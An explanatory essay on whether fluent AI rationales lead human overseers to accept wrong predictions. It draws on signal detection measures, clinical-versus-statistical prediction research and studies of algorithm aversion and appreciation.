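# Do fluent rationales lead human overseers to accept worse AI predictions?

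## What would it mean for a rationale to mislead an overseer?

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system recommends before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act calls for such oversight in high-stakes uses. Typically, the system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, an arrangement that *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made it easy to attach a paragraph of reasons to every answer. Showing these reasons is meant to help people catch bad answers, but a well-written paragraph could make any answer easier to accept, including a wrong one.

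Suppose a university has a few tutoring places and wants to give them to students who would otherwise drop out. An AI system reads one student's record and predicts that the student will fail. Below the prediction is a paragraph saying that the student passed two of six courses in the first semester, did no better in the second and owes tuition fees, a pattern that often comes before dropping out. The *prediction* is the answer, "will fail". The *rationale* is the text offered as the reason for the prediction, whether or not it describes how the system got there. The *overseer* is the adviser who reads both and must accept, reject or change the prediction.

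A rationale can be fluent, correct or faithful, and it can be any one of these without the others. It is fluent if it reads as clear, orderly and confident. It is correct if its statements are true and support the prediction, which the adviser can partly check against the student's file. It is faithful if it states what produced the prediction. Suppose the system relied mostly on the student's age and the parents' occupations, and a text generator then picked out more presentable facts. The paragraph about courses and fees would still be fluent and might be entirely true, but it would be unfaithful. A correct rationale can also accompany a wrong prediction, since some students with unpaid fees and bad grades graduate.

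Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They worried that a judge might take the explanation beside a forecast of reoffending for the model's real reasoning. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the available proxies give different results across tasks and models.

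Whether a rationale misleads an overseer depends on how it changes their decisions, compared with what they would have decided after seeing the prediction alone. Experimenters call the comparison group the prediction-only condition. An unfaithful rationale, one that doesn't reflect how the system works, doesn't necessarily mislead. In a thought experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works, but users still do better with it because the explanations look more sensible when the answer is right. Conversely, a perfectly faithful rationale doesn't help overseers catch errors if it reads just as well when the prediction is wrong.

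### Telling right from wrong, and simply accepting more

An overseer should accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is usually called *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is called *under-reliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026) give these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments.

An overseer's acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how accurate the decisions are. For example, an AI might make predictions about three students and be right about two, and an adviser might accept two of the three predictions. All three decisions are correct if the adviser accepts the two right predictions, but only one is correct if the adviser accepts the wrong prediction and one of the right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) therefore treats accuracy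 at a given acceptance rate as a range.

Measuring whether a rationale misleads an overseer requires two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right predictions that the overseer accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong predictions that the overseer accepts. A rationale that helps the overseer tell right predictions from wrong ones widens the gap between H and F, while one that merely persuades raises both.

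Psychologists have long had a way to separate these effects. Signal detection theory comes from research on how people pick out faint signals from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI output. Berger and colleagues turned it round, so that a "hit" means following correct advice. The theory supposes that each prediction leaves the overseer with some degree of conviction. Right predictions produce more conviction on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer accepts whatever clears a certain threshold. Two numbers describe this:

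d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the point that has that share of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below the middle, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first number, d′ ("d prime"), is *sensitivity*: the distance between the average conviction that right and wrong predictions produce, in standard deviations. At zero the overseer cannot tell them apart at all. The second number, c, is the *acceptance threshold*. A negative c means that the overseer leans towards accepting, a positive c towards rejecting. (The formulas assume that conviction varies equally for right and wrong predictions.)

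The acceptance rate for right predictions can't show by itself whether an overseer's sensitivity or willingness to accept has changed, and neither can the rate for wrong predictions. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch screens for rare targets. When they start to miss more, either their sensitivity has dropped or they have become more reluctant to report anything. Similarly, an overseer who accepts more right predictions after seeing rationales may have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept any prediction. Telling these apart also requires the acceptance rate for wrong predictions.

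In an invented example, an AI makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right. Without rationales, the overseer accepts 80% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. With rationales, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

| Outcome in 100 cases | Prediction only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction, accepted | 56 | 63 |
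| Right prediction, rejected | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong prediction, accepted | 12 | 21 |
| Wrong prediction, rejected | 18 | 9 |
| Overseer's decision correct | 74 | 72 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| Threshold c | −0.29 | −0.90 |

Under-reliance has halved, but over-reliance has risen from 12 cases to 21, and the overseer now does slightly worse overall. Someone who tracked only under-reliance would miss this and call the rationales a success. The lower threshold helps here, because this overseer started out too reluctant to accept predictions from an AI of this quality. If the rationales had only lowered the threshold to −0.90 and left d′ at 1.09, the overseer would have been right about 76 times. The lost sensitivity more than cancels that gain.

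Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, ran an experiment close to the tutoring case. Each of the 283 online participants in the analysis judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw how much each fact in the student's record counted towards it, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or written text. Among people with no experience of AI, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5, though the estimate is rough (95% interval 2 to 22).

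The switching had little to do with whether the AI was right. When the AI contradicted their first answer, inexperienced participants who saw the text switched to its answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.1, which means these participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong. For participants with AI experience, the corresponding rates were 51.1% and 36.9%, for a d′ of about 0.36. The researchers ran no statistical tests on these subgroup percentages, so conclusions about novices would be premature. It is also unclear how closely participants read the explanations. In one easy case, the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation, and 87% of those shown it missed it, although the AI's answer in that case agreed with what they already thought.

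Berger and colleagues found a quite different starting point when they pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's own view, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Four of the datasets also included explanations, mostly highlighted words and examples, and the researchers found no clear overall pattern in how these affected d′ or c.

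### When more acceptance pays

Whether a shift like the one in the table does harm depends on how good the AI is. Let p be the share of its predictions that are right. The overseer's accuracy is then

pH + (1 − p)(1 − F),

that is, right predictions accepted plus wrong predictions rejected. If rationales raise H by ΔH and F by ΔF, accuracy changes by pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF. This is a gain whenever

p > ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF).

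In the example, ΔH is 0.1 and ΔF is 0.3, so the break-even point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The AI was right only 70% of the time, so its rationales made the overseer less accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time, with ΔH and ΔF unchanged, the same rationales would raise the overseer's correct decisions from 78 to 84. If it were right 60% of the time, the rationales would lower that number from 72 to 66.

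The gain with the strong AI deserves some suspicion, though. An overseer who accepted all of its predictions would be right 90 times, so the rationales help mainly by making the overseer intervene less. The calculation also simplifies by holding H and F fixed while p changes. A better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and an overseer who knows that the AI is good will accept more of its predictions from the start.

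Berger and colleagues, like Spillner and colleagues, count acceptance only where the person and the AI first disagreed. With such rates, p must be the AI's accuracy in those disagreements, which tends to be lower than its overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, the AI was right 77% of the time overall. It disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disagreements. If the break-even point were 75%, using the overall figure instead of the one for disagreements would change the conclusion.

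So far both kinds of error have counted the same. If accepting a wrong prediction costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, the break-even point becomes

AΔF / (RΔH + AΔF).

In the example, the AI must be right more than 75% of the time for rationales that raise acceptance to do more good than harm. That threshold rises to 90% if accepting a wrong prediction is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, and falls to 50% if the reverse is true. Both thresholds can apply in the tutoring case, for example if leaving out a student who needs help is three times as bad as giving a place to one who doesn't. When the AI predicts that a student will fail, rejecting a right prediction is the worse mistake, so the rationales help overall if more than half of these predictions are right. When it predicts that a student will be fine, accepting a wrong prediction is the worse mistake, so the rationales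 help overall only if more than 90% of these predictions are right.

The overseer's best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Under a standard formula, the best c is ln(β)/d′, where β is (1 − p)/p multiplied by A/R. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* uses this formula to grade monkeys' choices. For the overseer without rationales, the best threshold is −0.77 if both errors are equally harmful, a clear lean towards acceptance. If accepting a wrong prediction is three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, it is +0.23, a mild lean towards rejection.

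This is why Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the overseer cannot tell which predictions are wrong. Accepting every prediction is then the best policy, yet one acceptance in ten will count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as siding with the AI, when the person and the AI disagree, more often than an ideally rational decision-maker would. They then split the shortfall from that ideal into two losses, one from relying too much or too little and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. These resemble c and d′. The objection seems right for judging a single decision. For comparing two groups of overseers who saw the same predictions, the simple count of wrong predictions accepted still works if it is reported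 with the count of right predictions rejected.

Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation computed from the full record and the AI's prediction contains no new information, so an ideally rational overseer who already has both gains nothing from it. Such an explanation can only help people who would otherwise overlook or misread something in the record. Explanations from a language model that brings in outside knowledge might be an exception.

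### More errors from one system, or the wrong system

"Accepting worse predictions" can mean two things. In the tutoring case, the adviser may accept more of a system's mistakes when its predictions come with written rationales. Or the university may choose the less accurate of two systems because its rationales are more persuasive.

The harms are separate. Suppose a rival system is right 80 times in 100 and gives no reasons. An overseer who accepts its predictions at the rates in the prediction-only column makes 76 correct decisions, compared with 72 for the system with rationales. A university that chooses the system with rationales because its paragraphs are impressive gets four fewer correct decisions in every hundred, and comparing that system with and without its rationales would not show the whole loss.

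Most experiments test only whether people accept more of one system's errors. In this convenient design, everyone sees the same predictions, and some people also see reasons for them. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The standard measures also fit this design, because they score acceptance case by case for a single source of advice.

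Evidence on the choice between systems is thinner and mostly indirect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children, and picked the advisor they would rather ask. In 40% of choices they picked the advisor that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, which was more often than they picked the advisor that matched them on both counts. Reasons can evidently outweigh the recommendation when people choose whom to consult. But moral dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell whether these participants chose a worse predictor. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) offers closer evidence on accuracy. People evaluated information more accurately with the most directive style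 of AI answer it tested, but they did not prefer that style to the more contemplative ones.

An overseer needs some knowledge of the systems' records to choose the better one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave each participant one AI adviser to talk with over five questions. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a reliably right AI 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21%. Among people who didn't get that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The university adviser also lacks this feedback, because whether a student graduates becomes clear only years later, and by then the tutoring may have changed the outcome.

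## Did experts with reasons predict better than statistical formulas?

Long before language models, psychologists compared experts' predictions, which came with reasons, to statistical predictions, which didn't. A prison psychiatrist who expects a man to break parole can point to his temper, his family and his excuses. A table of past parolees gives only the rate at which similar men reoffended. If good reasons went with good predictions, the psychiatrist should have predicted more accurately than the table.

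Psychologist Paul Meehl framed this comparison in its lasting form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In *clinical prediction*, an expert combines the evidence in their head. In *actuarial prediction*, a fixed statistical rule combines it, based on how often similar cases had each outcome. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates Meehl's question as whether the expert or the rule predicts more accurately when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. The data can include an expert's own impressions, as long as someone codes them for the rule. Meehl was comparing ways of combining evidence, and he expected people to keep gathering much of it. He also considered experts indispensable for open-ended questions.

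The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1 and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

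Burgess also compared his point score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the score. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the score. The score roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, even though it made a prediction for every man and the psychiatrists could skip hard cases by answering "uncertain".

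Meehl's book covered about 20 such comparisons, and the experts clearly won none of them.

### How large the advantage is

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula must have the same data, and the formula must be tested on new cases so that it doesn't get credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Under those conditions, they reached the same conclusion as Meehl had in 1954.

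The results look less lopsided in the larger reviews that followed, because many comparisons were ties. William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons in 2000. By Recht's account, formulas were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two sides were within about five points of each other in 48%, and experts were clearly ahead in under 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) focused on mental health practitioners and found that formulas won 52% of 48 comparisons, tied 38% and lost 10%. A Palo Alto University overview of tools for judging the risk of violence gives the average advantage of formulas as about 10% in Grove's review and 13% in Ægisdóttir's, rising to 17% for violent or criminal behaviour.

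The most relevant review for the university adviser covers hiring and admissions. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The last two columns below convert their averages into something easier to picture: how often each method would correctly rank two randomly chosen people, if predictions and outcomes follow bell curves. (The conversion is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.)

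| Outcome | Formula, r | Expert, r | Formula ranks a pair correctly | Expert ranks a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic measures | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the formulas' advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct as a ratio of correlations. For every hundred pairs of applicants, the formulas would rank about six more pairs correctly than the experts. That difference matters over thousands of decisions, but nobody would notice it from a few cases. Formulas had the higher raw correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students, where the correlation was 0.74 for faculty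 ratings and 0.54 for the formula, but the faculty had some achievement records that the formula lacked. Under the strictest correction for formulas fitting their own samples too well, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse.

Doctors have done better against statistical formulas than psychologists and hiring managers have. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons of such rules with doctors' judgment, covering 13 conditions, from blood clots to broken ankles. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed disease in similar shares of the patients they cleared. In eight the rule missed more, and in two it missed less but raised more false alarms.

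Sanders and colleagues suspect that most of the differences come from where each side set its threshold. In one of their studies, for example, doctors flagged 71% of the emergency patients who had a clot in the lung and 31% of those who didn't. A checklist flagged 96% and 75%. The study covered 8,138 patients who might have had a clot. If flagging a patient counts as accepting a prediction of disease, sensitivity (d′) was almost the same, at 1.05 for the doctors and 1.08 for the checklist. The checklist missed fewer clots because its threshold (c) was lower, at −1.21 compared with −0.03 for the doctors, so it flagged about three quarters of all patients.

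These comparisons differed from Meehl's because the doctors had examined the patients, while the rules used a few recorded facts. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors also used structured data collection, which may have disciplined their judgment. Most of the studies had weaknesses, but the most common one probably favoured the rules, so the doctors' results are hard to dismiss.

### Why formulas won

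Suppose a group of students have identical records, and 70% of students with such records drop out. A rule that always predicts dropout is right 70% of the time. An adviser who has no further information, but judges each case by intuition and predicts dropout for 70% of them, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Treating similar cases differently lowers accuracy unless the expert knows something that distinguishes the students who will drop out from those who won't.

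Experts also give facts the wrong weight. Psychologists separate this problem from inconsistency with the lens model, which Kuncel and colleagues use to explain their results. One formula, a weighted sum of the available facts, is fitted to the outcomes, and another to the expert's predictions. The expert's correlation with the outcome is then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, G is how closely the expert's weighted sum agrees with the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert applies their own weights. The last term covers insight that no weighted sum captures, and C measures how good that insight is.

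Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.9, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero. The expert's predictions then have a correlation of 0.43 with the outcome. A formula that uses the expert's imperfect weights but applies them consistently has an Rₛ of 1 and a correlation of 0.54. The expert would need a C of about 0.23 to match the formula through special insight. According to Kuncel and colleagues, C is typically zero or very small.

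In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He modelled each psychologist's judgments as a weighted sum of the test scores. The models' diagnoses tended to be more accurate than the psychologists' own, even though he had built the models from the psychologists' judgments and not from the correct diagnoses.

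In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes found that even linear models with unoptimised weights, which he called "improper", could predict better than experts. The weights could be equal or random, as long as each had the right sign.

A small example makes this less surprising. Three unrelated facts, measured on the same scale, predict students' grades, and their best weights are 3, 2 and 1. The best formula has a correlation of 0.60 with grades. An adviser who knows these weights but applies them with a consistency of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.48. A clerk who adds up the three facts has perfect consistency and a G of (3 + 2 + 1)/(√14 × √3), or about 0.93. The clerk's correlation is 0.56, so in this example rough weights reduce accuracy less than inconsistency does.

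Formulas get their weights from recorded outcomes. Experts could learn from outcomes too, but many don't see enough of them. An admissions officer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, and a therapist may never learn what happened to a patient who stops coming. Emergency doctors often get a scan result within hours, which may partly explain why they predicted about as well as the rules.

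Experts often credit their judgment to subtle patterns that no simple sum could capture. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, considered this belief largely illusory. Simple linear models can usually reproduce such judgments, and people often struggle to work out patterns among just two or three variables. If Faust is right, experts' accounts of their reasoning are often unfaithful in the same way an AI's rationale can be. The evidence is indirect, though, because a formula can reproduce someone's answers without describing how they reached them.

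*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found a similar gap between assessment and decision. Experts and language models rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether they should get disability benefits. Neither group's ratings were significantly related to how often it granted benefits. The language models scored much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility. Experts who rated themselves as humbler were no better at matching their decisions to their ratings.

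### More material, more confidence

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) comes closest to the problem of rationales. Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students the life history of a real patient in instalments. After each one, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes and stated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence rose with every instalment, but their accuracy barely changed. By the end, they thought far more of their answers were right than actually were.

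The extra material gave Oskamp's readers real information about the patient, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A paragraph of reasons under an AI's prediction could plausibly have the same effect, particularly if it only repeats facts from a record the overseer already has. But Oskamp's readers formed their own view of one patient, and nobody gave them a prediction or argued for it, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have accepted more wrong answers from someone else.

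### When an expert should override a formula

Meehl himself gave the best argument for letting experts overrule formulas. In his example, which Recht retells, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't account for, so anyone who knows about it should predict that he'll stay at home.

The odds are nine to one that he goes to the cinema, so a clue justifies predicting that he will stay in only if it is more than nine times as likely on a Friday when he stays in as on one when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but "he seemed tired at lunch" probably doesn't, even though it would sound sensible in a written explanation. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely had evidence as clear as a broken leg.

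Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong. When a formula is right 90% of the time, someone who reverses ten of its predictions at random will on average correct one error and introduce nine. An expert who can find real exceptions will do better, and Meehl proposed testing this by counting how often the overrides turn out to be right.

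In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw each applicant's test result as green, yellow or red, and could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly been spotting relevant facts that the test missed, the workers they hired as exceptions should have stayed at least as long as those the test favored.

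In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found more mixed results among bail judges. The large majority of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and many did no better than chance. A small minority did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative events. Some experts can therefore spot exceptions that a formula misses, but if everyone is allowed to override it, most of those people will lack that ability. Both studies measured how the decisions turned out, but neither tested whether judges or managers who could defend an override eloquently were more likely to be right.

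### Were the contests fair?

Experts have complained that researchers denied them their usual information, especially a conversation with the person they were assessing. That doesn't explain the results in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues point out that the experts there often knew more about the applicants than the formula did and were familiar with the job and the organisation. Faust also notes that more data doesn't necessarily make judgments more accurate. The complaint is stronger in medicine, where doctors who had examined the patient usually predicted about as well as the rules, and might have done worse with only the recorded facts.

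Missing outcomes are a harder problem. A parole board sees whether a man reoffends only if it releases him. If the board is good at spotting dangerous men and keeps them in prison, its correct predictions about them never enter the comparison. Kuncel and colleagues note that studying only the people who were hired tends to lower the measured accuracy of any method, including formulas. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had a better remedy because cases in their setting reached judges more or less by chance. They could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what stricter judges would have seen if they had released more people.

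A formula might also become less accurate when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues answer that a weighted sum can still predict well after quite large changes in the ideal weights, unless a fact that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. They knew of no such reversal in the hiring literature. This is reassuring for jobs that change slowly, but perhaps less so for a university that has just replaced its admissions test.

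Recht's deeper objection is that the contest is rigged. If predictions are scored by average accuracy, the best prediction for any case is determined by how often the outcome occurs among cases with the same data. Statistical rules then win "almost by definition", because the scoring method determines which kind of rule does best. This is right about the best possible rule, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular rule will win. Burgess's point count was far from optimal, and an expert with better weights could have beaten it.

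The objection does point to limits in the research. The studies compared experts with formulas on tasks that had few possible outcomes and data that could be coded, and a formula that is accurate on average may still be wrong about an unusual case. Recht also warns that relying on such formulas can erode the expertise people need to notice exceptions. But average accuracy is a sensible standard for an overseer who accepts or rejects hundreds of similar AI predictions, weighted where necessary by the harm each kind of error does.

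### Where language models fit

A language model resembles both the experts and the statistical formulas that Meehl compared. It is an algorithm, though usually not one fitted to the outcomes it is predicting, and it can give reasons as readily as any expert.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared how well four language models and ordinary regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum, predicted people's life satisfaction from survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The language models picked up broad links with income, health, education and perceived freedom, but they predicted less accurately than the regressions and had particular trouble with the least satisfied people. All four were smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Like Meehl's formulas, the regressions also had the advantage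 of being fitted to this kind of data.

In *Edustories* (2026), experts and language models predicted how real classroom cases had turned out. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and the models 46% to 58%. Only one model, Qwen-3-30B, reached the range of the weaker experts, and it is also small by 2026 standards. The experts and models also made different mistakes. The best expert tended to mistake failures for short-term successes, while the models struggled to tell short-term success from lasting success. An overseer might therefore catch some of a model's errors, unless the model's argument persuades them that its prediction is right.

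Neither study compared a leading 2026 model, a fitted formula and a group of experts on the same cases, so the ranking of the three could well have changed. Whatever the ranking is now, the ability to give reasons was a poor guide to accuracy in the older studies. Psychiatrists, hiring managers and admissions staff could all explain their predictions, yet formulas that explained nothing usually did as well or better. But those studies compared predictors and didn't compare overseers with and without rationales, so whether reading the reasons misleads people is a separate question.

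## Why do people reject accurate algorithms, and do explanations change that?

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, yet people are often reluctant to use them, even when they earn money for accurate forecasts. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human forecast to an algorithm's even though the algorithm's is more accurate. It is a form of under-reliance, and the problem that rationales have the best chance of fixing. If people reject accurate predictions because they don't understand where they come from, an explanation should help.

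### What happens when people see an algorithm err

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. For each of a series of real former students, they saw eight facts, including test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then estimated the student's percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. The researchers told them about a statistical model that used the same facts and drew on hundreds of past students.

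Three of the four groups first practiced on 15 students, without pay. One group made forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, and the third saw both its own forecasts and the model's. The fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then forecast results for ten new students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

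The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, while participants' own were off by 27, so choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts during practice were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in three further studies. In two of them, participants guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. In the third, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Pride in one's own judgment therefore can't be the whole explanation, though people did choose the model more often over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

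Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model beat the human during practice. Even those who saw the model win were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster would land within five percentiles of the truth. The last row below gives the actual rates, calculated from average earnings.

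| What participants saw in practice | Their guess for the model | Their guess for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Participants were all too optimistic about accuracy, and seeing the model's errors made their opinion of it more accurate. Those who saw both sets of forecasts estimated, on average, that the model led by about five points, when its actual lead was four. Yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. They gave their estimates after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the estimates. Mistaken beliefs about accuracy therefore don't fully explain the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human, especially if they had seen the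 model err.

Participants may have forgiven human errors more easily because they expected humans to improve. They rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. Consistency was a large part of why formulas beat experts in the older studies. But the ten paid forecasts came without feedback, so people had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

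The task's apparent difficulty also mattered. In another of the studies, participants who were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were less likely to choose the model than those with stricter payment rules, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, in print 2018) found a simple remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, but some could adjust the algorithm's forecasts if they chose it. Those participants chose the algorithm considerably more often and made better forecasts as a result, even though they were given no argument for the individual forecasts. The effect held even when they could make only small adjustments, and allowing larger ones made little difference. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, but not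 to have needed much. A tight limit also caps the harm from a bad adjustment, whereas the hiring managers and judges could override freely.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. Their participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's future place in the charts, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone got the same number as advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

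Psychologists measure this movement as the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses 70 kilos, is advised 80 and settles on 74 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Neither Logg and colleagues' participants nor the group that skipped the practice in the 2015 experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes. The 2015 group also started out more confident in the model than in the human, by 3.04 to 2.70 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 3.75 to 2.92 in the largest. People may expect a lot from algorithms until they see one fail.

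People's preference for algorithms also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice. When participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

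How people respond to algorithms also depends on the task. Logg and colleagues cite older studies in which people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and in which imagined patients followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. But on logic problems, people agreed more with the same argument when they thought a computer had produced it. That last result is a reason for caution about rationales, because the label "computer" alone made an argument more convincing.

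A large meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, found that people tend to prefer AI for a task when they think that AI is more capable than humans at it and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Otherwise they tend to prefer humans. Predicting whether a student will drop out is hard to classify this way, because an adviser could see it as a statistical problem or as a judgment about a particular student.

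Another meta-analysis, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who judge advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" among the decision-makers. This counts against the idea that aversion disappears once people have a real decision to make, though some of the language-model experiments described below found no such effect.

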